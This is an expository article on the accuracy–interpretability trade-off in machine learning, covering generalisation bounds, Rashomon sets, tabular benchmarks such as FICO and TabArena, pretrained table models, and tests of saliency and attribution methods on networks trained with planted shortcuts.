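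Suppose a drug is dangerous only for old patients with weak kidneys who also take a second drug. An additive model, which sums one curve per feature, can't represent this, and more data won't help. With a million records, an opaque method will find the pattern and the additive model will be less accurate. With 300 records, the opaque method may find dozens of chance three-way patterns, and the additive model may predict better. If no such pattern exists and records are plentiful, the two will be about equally accurate.

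### The trade-off in numbers

For a finite set of models, a standard bound shows how these effects combine. Take one fixed model and $n$ training cases. Hoeffding's inequality, a basic result about averages, says that the chance of its training error differing from its true error by more than $t$ is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. With $|H|$ models, the chance that any of them is off by more than $t$ is at most $|H|$ times that. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $t$ gives

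$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

The learned model is the one in the set with the lowest training error. Its true error is at most $t$ above its training error, and the best model's true error is at most $t$ below its training error. The excess error, which is the gap in true error between the learned model and the best one in the set, is therefore at most $2t$.

Now compare 1,000 interpretable models with $10^{12}$ opaque ones, and suppose that the best interpretable model has an error rate 0.02 higher than the best opaque one. Measured against the best opaque model, the bounds on excess error are:

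| Training cases | Interpretable models | Opaque models |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.146 + 0.02 = 0.166 | 0.250 |
| 100,000 | 0.015 + 0.02 = 0.035 | 0.025 |

The interpretable set has the better guarantee with 1,000 cases, the two sets are equal at about 27,000, and the opaque set has the better guarantee with 100,000. If the best interpretable model were as good as the best opaque one, the interpretable set would have the better guarantee at every sample size, though by 10 million cases the difference would be only 0.001.

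These are bounds, not measured errors. They hold for any data, so real models usually do much better, and a smaller bound for one set doesn't prove that its model will be more accurate on a particular dataset.

Dziugaite and colleagues also describe a case that favours opaque models. If a set of models contains a nearly perfect one, the estimation error can shrink in proportion to $C/n$ instead of $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ measures how rich the set is. With $C = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the error is 0.01 instead of 0.1, ignoring constants. When only the opaque set contains such a model, the faster rate can outweigh the benefit of the interpretable set's smaller size.

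One assumption that matters for an expert who checks features is that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. Measured on such cases, Zech's pneumonia network was accurate when it could use the difference between hospitals. A constraint that stopped it from recognising the hospital would have counted as reducing its accuracy, even if it had improved the results in Indiana.

The other condition is that whoever marks the models as interpretable must do so without looking at the training data. A doctor who inspects a fitted curve, rejects it and asks for another model breaks this condition. The guarantee for the small set of acceptable models then no longer applies, but the weaker guarantee for the full set still does.

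Even when an accurate, interpretable model exists, finding it can take too much computing time. Consider a rule that predicts disease if a patient meets every condition on any one of three short lists. A doctor could read it easily, but with many features no efficient method can reliably learn such a rule from data, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Every such rule can also be written as a single list of requirements that must all hold, each of the form "this or that or the other", and an efficient method exists for learning lists of this kind. But with only 20 yes-or-no features there are 64,000 possible requirements, so the learned list may be far too long to read.

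### Many good models for the same data

The constraint analysis does not determine how much worse the best interpretable model is. One approach is to ask how many good models there are. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

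The Rashomon set makes the idea precise. For a set of models $F$ and a margin $\theta$, it is

$$\{\, f \in F : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \,\}$$

where $\hat{L}(f)$ is the error of model $f$ on the training data and $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest such error. With $\theta = 0.01$ and error rates as the measure, it contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in $F$ that belong to this set.

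Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. The first version of their argument assumes that the simple models are a random sample of all complex models. If 1% of the complex models are good and the sample contains 500 models, the chance that none of the 500 is good is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. If only one in 100,000 is good, that chance rises to 99.5%.

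Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody chooses simple models at random, so their second version replaces random choice with two assumptions. The first is that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, meaning that the two give similar outputs. The second is that the measure of error changes smoothly, so that similar models have similar errors. The good models can then be treated as a region that holds a limited number of non-overlapping balls. If the balls are wide enough, each contains a simple model. A larger region fits more balls, so more simple models are good.

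The first assumption is plausible for tabular data. For example, a large ensemble of decision trees is equivalent to one very deep tree, which a shallower tree can often approximate. But the strongest guarantees depend on the Rashomon set for the whole population, which nobody can observe, so a practitioner can't confirm in advance that the theorem applies.

Semenova and colleagues therefore looked for indirect evidence in 38 public datasets. They estimated the Rashomon ratio among decision trees of depth seven, with a margin of 0.05, and compared five learning methods of varying complexity. Wherever the ratio was large, all five methods performed similarly, though this allows differences of about five percentage points, which might matter to a hospital. Even a large ratio here means roughly one good tree in $10^{39}$. No realistic random sample of simple models would include a good one at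 that rate, so the lottery version of the argument can't explain the result, and the argument has to rest on the closeness assumption.

An easy check is to run several standard methods on the dataset. If they score about the same, a search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed. This is only a hint, because the methods also scored alike on some datasets with a small Rashomon ratio.

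### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noise in the outcomes is one reason so many models are about equally good. Some of this noise comes from clerical errors in the recorded outcomes, and some comes from things no record contains. For example, whether someone is arrested within two years of leaving prison depends partly on whether they will find a job.

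A small calculation shows part of the effect. Suppose model A is wrong in 10% of cases and model B in 16%, and then a random 20% of the outcomes flip. An error rate of $e$ becomes $0.8e + 0.2(1-e)$, which is 26% for A and 29.6% for B. The gap shrinks from 6 points to 3.6, so with a margin of 5 points, the flips bring B into the Rashomon set.

How much worse B is depends on what causes the flips. If they reflect real chance in the world, B is only 3.6 points worse at predicting what happens. If they are clerical errors, B is still 6 points worse at predicting the true outcomes, and the gap looks smaller only because some records are wrong. Someone who knows how staff recorded the outcomes can help determine which is the case.

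Semenova, Chen and colleagues trace a longer path from noise to simple models, which includes the analyst's own decisions:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. For a model with error rate $e$, the variance of the error on a single case is $e(1-e)$, which rises from 0.09 to 0.19 for model A.
2. Training error then becomes a less reliable guide to error on new cases, so complex models are more likely to fit accidents.
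3. The analyst notices this when testing on separate data, and switches to simpler models, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler set, a larger share of the models is good. Extra depth adds bad trees much faster than good ones.

They prove the fourth step for decision trees, assuming that every end point of a good tree classifies clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly and that some features are of little use by themselves. The ratio also fell as models became more complex in the 19 datasets they examined. For the third step, they added noise to four datasets and found that an automatic procedure for setting tree depth chose shallower trees as the noise increased. In another experiment, they kept the set of models fixed and flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, and the number of good trees rose on average. They concede that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets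 rests mostly on experiments like these rather than on tight mathematical bounds.

### Where the argument fails

The reasoning is weakest when a complicated rule determines the outcome with little or no noise. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) say that Rashomon sets can then be extremely small. They use this to explain why imitating an opaque model is harder than replacing it with a simple one. A surrogate has to reproduce the opaque model's outputs, which contain no noise, so simplifying it usually reduces its accuracy, but a simple model trained on the real, noisy outcomes may lose no accuracy.

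Many image tasks come close to the difficult case. If a photograph clearly shows a dog, the label involves little randomness, but the rule connecting the pixels to "dog" is very complicated. The closeness assumption is also doubtful, because a small tree that tests a few pixels is unlikely to behave like a good network. Semenova, Rudin and Parr warn that the trees they used to estimate Rashomon ratios may not suit images.

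MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, is one exception, because the digits are so easy to tell apart that almost any method does well. But a simple model would still have pixels as its features, so an expert would have little to check. For raw images, Rudin hopes to rely on networks with built-in interpretability, which the theorems don't cover.

Very small models can lose accuracy on tables too. In their survey *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021), Rudin and five colleagues write that there is almost always a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, meaning the use of few features or rules. They say only that there is no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Whether that distinction helps depends on the expert. A doctor who can spend an afternoon studying 56 graphs may not have to give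 up any accuracy, while a nurse who needs to memorise a score may have to accept a less accurate one.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

If many models are about equally accurate, an expert can choose one whose features make sense. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with data that FICO, a US credit-scoring company, released for a competition on explaining opaque models. The task is to use 23 features of people's credit history to predict who will default on a loan. A decision tree with seven end points and an eight-layer neural network were each right about 72% of the time, although the organisers had believed that no accurate interpretable model existed for the task.

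The models reached similar accuracy in different ways. The team scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much each model's loss, a measure of its error, increased:

| Model | Accuracy | Outside risk estimate | Credit enquiries in the last six months | Share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.723 | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Support vector machine with curved boundaries (opaque) | 0.727 | +15% | +1% | +12% |
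| Logistic regression | 0.731 | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 0.738 | +1% | +8% | 0% |

The differences in accuracy are within the variation between test samples, which was about 0.02. But the boosted trees rely heavily on the outside risk estimate, and the additive model hardly uses it. A lender who didn't trust that estimate could choose the additive model without any visible loss of accuracy. The feature a model relies on most also doesn't necessarily reflect a fact about borrowers, since another model can do as well while hardly using it.

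For some simple kinds of model, an expert can now search the whole Rashomon set instead of comparing a few models. TreeFARMS finds every small decision tree within a chosen margin of the best, and TimberTrek displays them, including the 1,365 best trees for one set of re-arrest records. An expert can filter such a collection for trees that avoid a certain feature, or in which more past offences never lower the predicted risk. Similar programs exist for small additive models and points tables. Rudin and colleagues say that this removes a bottleneck, since a data scientist normally has to formulate and solve a new problem each time the expert objects to something.

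Unlike editing a finished model, setting a margin limits the loss of accuracy in advance. Hsiao's team lost 0.05 in accuracy when they corrected their earthquake model by hand. A search with a margin of 0.01 would have returned only models that lost at most 0.01 on the training data. The guarantee for new cases weakens by the size of the margin. In the earlier example with 1,000 interpretable models and 1,000 cases, letting the expert pick any model within 0.01 of the best raises the bound from 0.166 to 0.176.

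The expert's choice also adds information that the test scores lack. Rudin and colleagues cite work on medical images and health records in which changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts training, could greatly change how the model behaved. Knowledge of the subject can sometimes distinguish such models when more testing on the same data can't.

But the search may find no acceptable model. If a shortcut predicts the outcome well enough, every model within the margin may rely on it, and avoiding it will lower the score on data where the shortcut works. The expert then has to accept a lower score on the existing data or collect data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the outcome.

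## Benchmarks: the measured difference in accuracy

In theory, an interpretable model can be as accurate as an opaque one or much less accurate, depending on the data. Finding out how often each happens, and how large the gap is, requires measurement. The broadest comparisons use tables with named columns, so their results don't carry over to images or text.

### The FICO challenge

A seven-leaf tree matched a deep network on credit data from the 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which FICO organised with Google and researchers from several universities. Entrants had to build an opaque model that predicted who would default on a home-equity loan, then explain how it worked.

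Within about a week, Rudin's team at Duke University realised that the task didn't need an opaque model, so they ignored the rules and entered an interpretable one. It consisted of several small models that a bank customer could follow one at a time. The team also provided a website where people could explore how each credit factor affected the result.

The entry didn't win. After the deadline, the organisers decided not to show interactive displays to the judges, so the judges never tried the website. FICO ran a separate evaluation and gave the team an award. As far as Rudin knows, every other team entered an opaque model.

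Before the organisers announced the results, they asked the audience to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of killing the patient and a robot with a 2% risk that couldn't answer questions. All but one person chose the robot. Rudin objects that the audience wasn't offered a robot that could explain itself, or told which patients the two percentages came from.

The contest is good evidence that specialists can assume they need an opaque model without checking whether they do. But we can infer little from it about how often they are wrong, because loan defaults are noisy, and simple models should in theory do well on noisy outcomes.

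### The price in AUC

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure the difference in accuracy on a wider range of data. Eight of their datasets have yes-or-no outcomes, including diabetes, heart disease and spam. On each, they compared an additive model, a sum of smooth curves without pair terms, with four kinds of opaque model: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. They tuned every model and repeated the comparison on 20 random splits, with 75% of the cases for training and 25% for testing.

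They also asked how well someone could predict the outcome from the explanations alone. One type of explanation is the partial dependence curve. For blood pressure, the curve shows the opaque model's average prediction when everyone's blood pressure is set to 120, then 130, 140 and so on, with their other features unchanged. The prediction for a new patient is a constant plus the value of each curve at that patient's value for the feature. Nothing else is fitted to the data, so the result depends on what the curves contain.

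Selbæk and Hammer applied the same procedure to the other explanations. Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case, produce numbers for individual cases, so they averaged the numbers for cases with similar feature values to get curves. Accumulated local effects are already curves, built from the effects of small changes in a feature among cases with similar values of it.

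| Source of the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model | 0.900 |
| Shapley values alone | 0.895 |
| Partial dependence curves alone | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Accumulated local effects alone | 0.870 |
| LIME alone | 0.845 |

The 0.017 gap between the opaque and additive models means that, out of 1,000 random pairs of a positive and a negative case, the opaque models rank 17 more pairs correctly. The best opaque model on each dataset would probably lead by more than the average of the four opaque models does. But adding pair terms to the additive models, as an explainable boosting machine does, might have narrowed the gap.

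Selbæk and Hammer think these results count somewhat against Rudin's advice to avoid opaque models in high-stakes decisions. The opaque model is more accurate, and its Shapley values carry almost as much information about the outcome as the additive model does. They add that the debate also depends on things their scores don't measure, such as whether people can contest a decision.

But an expert who checks features needs to know how the model makes its predictions, and the explanations do worse at showing this. Across all 13 real datasets, including five with numerical outcomes, the curves from Shapley values accounted for about 80% of the variance in the opaque models' predictions, partial dependence curves for 70%, and LIME for 54%.

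A small example shows what can go missing. Suppose a model computes

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$$

where each feature is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and the two are independent. When we average over $x_2$, the product disappears and the curve for $x_1$ is just $x_1$. The same happens for $x_2$. Each of the three terms has a variance of 1, so the curves account for two-thirds of the variance and give no hint that the product exists. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, no other sum of single-feature curves comes closer to the model than the partial dependence curves do.

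They attribute the opaque models' remaining lead to such interactions. If they are right, the extra accuracy comes from the part of the model that the curves can't show. An expert could approve every curve and still not know why the opaque model is more accurate than the additive one, or whether a specialist would accept the reason.

Correlated features also cause problems for partial dependence, because changing one feature alone creates impossible cases, such as a 150-kilogram patient with a 60-centimetre waist. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.85 between features, the curves reproduced about 90% of the variance in tree ensembles' predictions, but only 54% for a neural network. Selbæk and Hammer also excluded one real dataset because the curves for one model predicted its output far worse than a constant guess would. They acknowledge that this removed their clearest real example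 of the failure, so their averages may make partial dependence look safer than it is.

### The choice of interpretable model

The size of the gap also depends on which interpretable model is used in the comparison. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods for predicting numbers and seven for predicting yes-or-no outcomes on 216 real datasets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks (PMLB), a public collection. Each method got up to 50 tuning attempts per dataset, within limits that kept the models small, such as a maximum of six levels for decision trees.

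For the 137 datasets with numerical outcomes, the measure of accuracy was $R^2$, the share of the variance that a model explains. Explainable boosting machines ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came behind them, along with an additive neural network called IGANN and a penalised polynomial regression. Ordinary linear regression was in the bottom group.

For the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, Billa and colleagues used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. Explainable boosting machines had a slight advantage and a method called naive Bayes did badly, but the others overlapped too much to rank. They also tried to predict the best method from properties of the dataset, such as its size and how close it was to linear. This worked for numerical outcomes but not yes-or-no ones, so they recommend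 trying several methods.

The study included no opaque models, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable one. It does show how a comparison can exaggerate that loss. If a researcher compares a neural network with linear regression on numerical data, an additive model may be able to close part of the gap. Model settings also affect the results. An earlier study found that IGANN could beat explainable boosting machines, which Billa and colleagues attribute to that study setting the number of pair terms to zero.

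Some interpretable models also take more computing time. A program that searches for optimal sparse trees took about a hundred times as long as the usual method and was no more accurate, but it produced much smaller trees. Those are probably worth the extra time if an expert has to read them.

Billa and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The comparison focused on additive models and rated explainable boosting machines and IGANN among the best at combining the two. But it ranked decision trees low on interpretability, which Billa and colleagues call counter-intuitive. A claim that a model combines accuracy and interpretability well is only as convincing as the method used to score interpretability.

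### Against the strongest opaque models

TabArena, a public ranking that its maintainers update as new methods appear, compares explainable boosting machines with much stronger competitors. It uses 51 datasets, 38 for predicting categories and 13 for predicting numbers. According to *Position* (2026), an essay on the evidence behind claims of record performance, TabArena scores yes-or-no tasks by AUC, tasks with more categories by log-loss (which penalises confident mistakes) and numerical tasks by the typical size of the error.

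The ranking combines the results into an Elo rating, as in chess. A random forest with default settings is fixed at 1000, and a method rated $d$ points above another should beat it on a share of datasets equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A narrow win counts as much as a large one, so the ranking also reports "improvability". This is how much lower the error of the best method on a dataset is than the error of the method in question, averaged over datasets. *TabArena* (2025), the paper that introduced the ranking, includes these results for methods that were tuned and then blended from several versions:

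| Method | Elo | Expected share of wins against the explainable boosting machine | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 83% | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 80% | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1489 | 76% | 7.6% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1446 | 71% | 9.1% |
| TabPFNv2 (pretrained) | 1414 | 67% | 8.3% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1292 | – | 14.4% |

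The explainable boosting machine should beat the default random forest on 84% of datasets, but it loses to each of these opaque methods on most datasets. The losses may still be small. If its AUC on a dataset is 0.900, its error (1 − AUC) is 0.100. A best method with 14.4% less error would have an AUC of 0.914, and a LightGBM model with LightGBM's average improvability would have an AUC of about 0.907. Whether the 0.007 difference between LightGBM and the explainable boosting machine matters to a hospital depends on how it uses the predictions.

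Blending makes the model harder to read, since a blend of several explainable boosting machines has several sets of curves. A single tuned machine was rated 1236.

### Pretrained table models

By 2026, pretrained table models had moved well ahead of boosted trees' 2025 ratings. Most methods start afresh on each dataset, but these models learn in advance how to make predictions from tables in general. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, describe the usual recipe:

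1. Draw a random network of causes and effects. Compute each variable from its causes using a randomly chosen function.
2. Make some of the variables the columns of an artificial table and another the outcome. Discard tables in which the columns don't help to predict the outcome.
3. Show a neural network the table with the outcomes of some rows hidden, and adjust the network until it predicts them well. Repeat this with a huge number of tables.
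4. For a real dataset, feed the network all the rows with known outcomes together with the new case. It outputs a prediction without any further training.

In Cheng and colleagues' copy of the ranking, which has 99 entries, Kumo-Tabular is rated 1957 and TabPFN-3.5 is rated 1859. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developer's own report, gives its model a rating of 1866, with a margin of error of several dozen points. Ratings shift as entries join, so these are only roughly comparable with those of 2025. If the blended explainable boosting machine were still rated near 1292, TabPFN-3.5 should beat it on about 96% of datasets. For Rudin's claim that simple methods usually match complex ones on tables to hold, simple methods must therefore match stronger models than in 2018, though the ratings do not measure the size of each win.

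These models are also harder to inspect than a boosted ensemble. The same network, with the same weights, makes predictions about loans, factory pumps and pneumonia. How it uses a column depends on the rows it receives along with the new case, so an expert can't determine from the weights alone how it uses age or blood pressure in a particular dataset.

### Making pretrained models easier to read

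One response is to use a pretrained model to help choose which features to combine in an additive model that the expert can read. Jia, Singh, Caruana and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called TabDistill in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*. They first apply TabPFN, the pretrained model, to the dataset. A second program then hides many combinations of features to find which groups jointly affect TabPFN's predictions. The groups found most often become the interaction terms of an explainable boosting machine, which trains on the real outcomes in the usual way. TabPFN therefore has no direct influence on the shape of any curve.

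Jia and colleagues tested this on 79 datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than 10 features. For numerical outcomes, their method had an average rank of 3.52 out of nine across different numbers of interaction terms, compared with 4.64 for the standard way of choosing pairs. In a separate comparison of six models on PMLB datasets with numerical outcomes, the average rank was 1.63 for TabPFN, 2.26 for the explainable boosting machine with four suggested interactions, and 3.30 for XGBoost.

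An additive model beat boosted trees here but usually lost to them in TabArena. The small datasets here may explain the difference, since they favour a restricted set of models. TabArena's opaque methods also benefited from tuning and blending. Ranks don't measure how much the suggested interactions improved accuracy.

An expert might have reservations because TabDistill can suggest interactions among three features, which don't fit on a single heat map, and because its suggestions depend on how much data it uses. When Jia and colleagues used 100 cases instead of 500, only 60% of the eight chosen interactions stayed the same. The standard method was about as unstable, at 58%.

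Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, keep the pretrained network and replace only its last step. Their method, KernelICL, turns every case into a list of numbers $h(x)$ and predicts with a weighted average of known outcomes:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_i w_i y_i, \qquad w_i \propto e^{-\gamma \lVert h(x)-h(x_i)\rVert^2}$$

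Past cases close to the new one get the most weight, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. If the weights of past patients who died add up to 0.3, the predicted risk of death is 30%, and a doctor can look up those patients.

On 55 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the versions of KernelICL had accuracies of 82.79% to 82.88%. TabICL, the pretrained model they are based on, reached 83.05% alone and 83.33% as an ensemble. The loss in accuracy is small, but the predictions then rely on long lists of past cases. In the version that averages a fixed number of nearest neighbours, the most accurate setting used about 12% of the training data, or about 1,200 patients in a dataset of 10,000. With five neighbours, accuracy fell to 81.28%.

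KernelICL shows which past cases affect a prediction, but the network that decides which cases are similar remains opaque. A doctor who sees five similar patients can't tell whether the network matched them by blood sugar or by hospital. Miftachov and colleagues measured how alike the five patients were on each feature in a diabetes dataset, and found them closest on blood sugar and body mass index, which are established risk factors. This suggests that the network relies on sensible features, but patients can also be alike on a feature that only correlates with the one the network uses.

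A third approach is to have the pretrained network produce an additive model directly. Miftachov and colleagues describe GAMformer, which outputs a curve for each feature in a single pass. An expert could check these curves like any others, without understanding the network that produced them.

### When the test data has the same shortcuts

Researchers usually compare accuracy by splitting one dataset at random into training and test data, so a shortcut that works in one also works in the other. Both kinds of model can use a shortcut contained in one column, but an opaque model can also use shortcuts that exist only in combinations of many columns, such as a pattern of laboratory tests that identifies a hospital. Some of the opaque model's lead in accuracy may come from these combined shortcuts.

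Suppose an additive model classifies 800 of 1,000 test patients correctly and an opaque model classifies 820 correctly, but the opaque model gets 50 of its 820 right only by using a pattern that identifies the hospital. At a new hospital that pattern is useless, and the opaque model gets half of those 50 right by chance. Its score falls to 795, which is 5 below the additive model's. The random split can also understate the opaque model's advantage. This happens if the additive model relies on a shortcut in a single column and its curves can't represent a more lasting pattern that the opaque model finds.

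Billa and colleagues tested their models under changed conditions that left most shortcuts intact. For yes-or-no outcomes, they altered the proportion of positive cases in the test data. For numerical outcomes, they trained on three-quarters of the range and tested on the rest. The models' ranking on numerical outcomes stayed largely the same. But the test cases still came from the same sources, so a column that revealed the source would have remained useful.

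BeyondArena, a newer collection of 142 datasets that Cheng and colleagues also used, includes more demanding splits. Some keep related rows together, so that the model is tested on groups it wasn't trained on, and others test on later data. An organisation with records from several hospitals can run a similar test by leaving out one hospital at a time and comparing the opaque model's lead there with its lead on a random split. If the lead disappears, it probably came from patterns specific to individual hospitals, but even if it persists, the model may still rely on a shortcut that every hospital shares, as with chest drains.

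Benchmarks also use the same uncorrected data table for every method, so they don't measure any accuracy that people gain by reading a model and fixing errors in the data, as Rudin's team did with New York's power grid.

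## Controlled tests: explaining opaque models with a planted flaw

An organisation that chooses an opaque model for its accuracy still has to find out which features the model uses. Post-hoc explanations are the usual tool, but they are hard to verify because nobody knows for certain what a real model relies on. Researchers therefore test them by planting a shortcut in the training data, confirming that the network relies on it, and checking whether the explanations show it.

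### How the main methods work

The simplest heat map of an image comes from the gradient. Let $F(x)$ be the network's score for one class, such as "pneumonia", and $x_i$ the brightness of pixel $i$. The map shows

$$\left|\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

which is how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. These maps tend to be noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added. Another variant, guided backpropagation, works back through the network from the score to the pixels and discards negative signals on the way.

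A gradient can miss a feature that matters. Suppose the score rises with a feature until the feature reaches 1 and then stays flat, so that $F(x)=\min(x,1)$. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the score would drop from 1 to 0 without the feature. Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a baseline input $x'$, often a black image, and adding up the gradients along the way to the real input:

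$$IG_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the feature gets a credit of $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the whole difference in score. The credit depends on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets no credit, because $x_i-x'_i$ is zero.

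LIME needs only the model's outputs. It makes many altered copies $z$ of the input, for example by greying out patches of an image, and records the prediction $f(z)$ for each. Then it fits a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The weights of $g$ are the explanation, and they hold only near the chosen case. If $f(x)=x^2$, the fitted line has a slope of about 6 near $x=3$ and about $-6$ near $x=-3$.

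Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be revealed, are easiest to follow with two features. Suppose the predicted risk of death is 10% with both features hidden, 30% with only age revealed, 20% with only temperature revealed, and 60% with both. If age comes first, it adds 20 points and temperature then adds 30. If temperature comes first, it adds 10 and age then adds 40. The averages are 30 points for age and 20 for temperature, which add up to the full rise of 50. For $d$ features, the formula is

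$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of the other features and $v(S)$ is the prediction with only the features in $S$ revealed. A cruder method, occlusion, removes one feature at a time from the complete input. In the example it credits age with 40 points and temperature with 30. The total of 70 is too high because the effect that needs both features counts twice.

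With concept activation vectors (TCAV), a person can test a concept they have named, such as "hospital tag". They collect images that show the concept and images that don't, and record the activity $h$ of one of the network's inner layers for each. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups, and its weights $v_C$ give the direction in that layer that corresponds to the concept. For any image, the sensitivity of the score for class $k$ is then

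$$\nabla_h F_k(h)\cdot v_C$$

A positive value means that moving the layer's activity towards the concept raises the score. The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images for which this value is positive. Experts get the result in their own vocabulary, but they have to think of the concept first.

The last method ranks training examples instead of features. The influence of a training example $x_i$ on a test case $x_t$ is

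$$I(x_t,x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It estimates how the loss on the test case would change if the training example counted for slightly more. Take a model that predicts the same number $\theta$ for everyone, the average of the training outcomes, with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$. Here $H$ is 1 and the influence is $-(\theta-y_t)(\theta-y_i)$. If $\theta$ is 5 and the test outcome is 8, a training outcome of 9 has an influence of $-12$, so it helps, and a training outcome of 1 has an influence of $+12$, so it hurts. If the most influential training images for an X-ray all have the same hospital tag on them, a radiologist has reason to be suspicious.

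### From random weights to planted shortcuts

In an early test of heat maps, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and five colleagues replaced networks' learned weights with random ones. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains the trained network should change. Many methods produced identical explanations anyway, according to the summary in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

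This test is a low bar because a map can depend on the weights and still describe the model wrongly. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set a more realistic task. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis in X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag in the images, but the engineer doesn't know this. They ask whether explanations could reveal the problem before a hospital uses the network.

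To find out, they built such networks on purpose:

1. They chose a shortcut and a class to go with it. On hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, they altered the "pre-puberty" images by adding a tag with the letters MGH, adding vertical stripes, or blurring the background.
2. They trained networks on the altered images, and others for comparison.
3. They took images that a network did not assign to the pre-puberty class, added the shortcut, and counted how many switched to that class. The share that switched is the spurious score:

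$$P(\text{predicts the class with the shortcut added} \mid \text{predicts another class without it})$$

4. They called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts.

If the tag switches the network's prediction for 180 out of 200 images, for instance, the score is 0.9 and the network counts as reliant on the tag. The team repeated the procedure with knee X-rays and with photographs of ten dog breeds.

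They then compared explanations from the flawed and the sound networks in three ways. The first measure, for a known shortcut, tests whether a flawed network's explanation singles out the shortcut in an image that contains it. The "cause-for-concern" measure is for an unknown shortcut. The engineer has only ordinary images, so this measure compares the flawed and sound networks' explanations for those. If the explanations look alike, the engineer gets no warning. The false-alarm measure tests whether a sound network's explanation wrongly singles out the shortcut in an image that contains it.

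For heat maps, all three measures use an index of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. As a rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. The results for the hand X-rays were:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tag: flawed network's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
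| Known blur: flawed network's map and a map of the blur alone | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Unknown tag: flawed and sound networks' maps of untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: sound network's map of a tagged image and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

### Known shortcuts, unknown shortcuts and false alarms

An engineer who already suspected the tag could use these maps to support the suspicion. They would need to look at tagged images and ask for the explanation of the pre-puberty score in particular. Blur was much harder to detect, even for someone looking for it. (Another set of figures in the study's appendix gives far higher similarities for blur, from 0.49 to 0.92, and doesn't explain the difference. The study's conclusions follow the low figures.)

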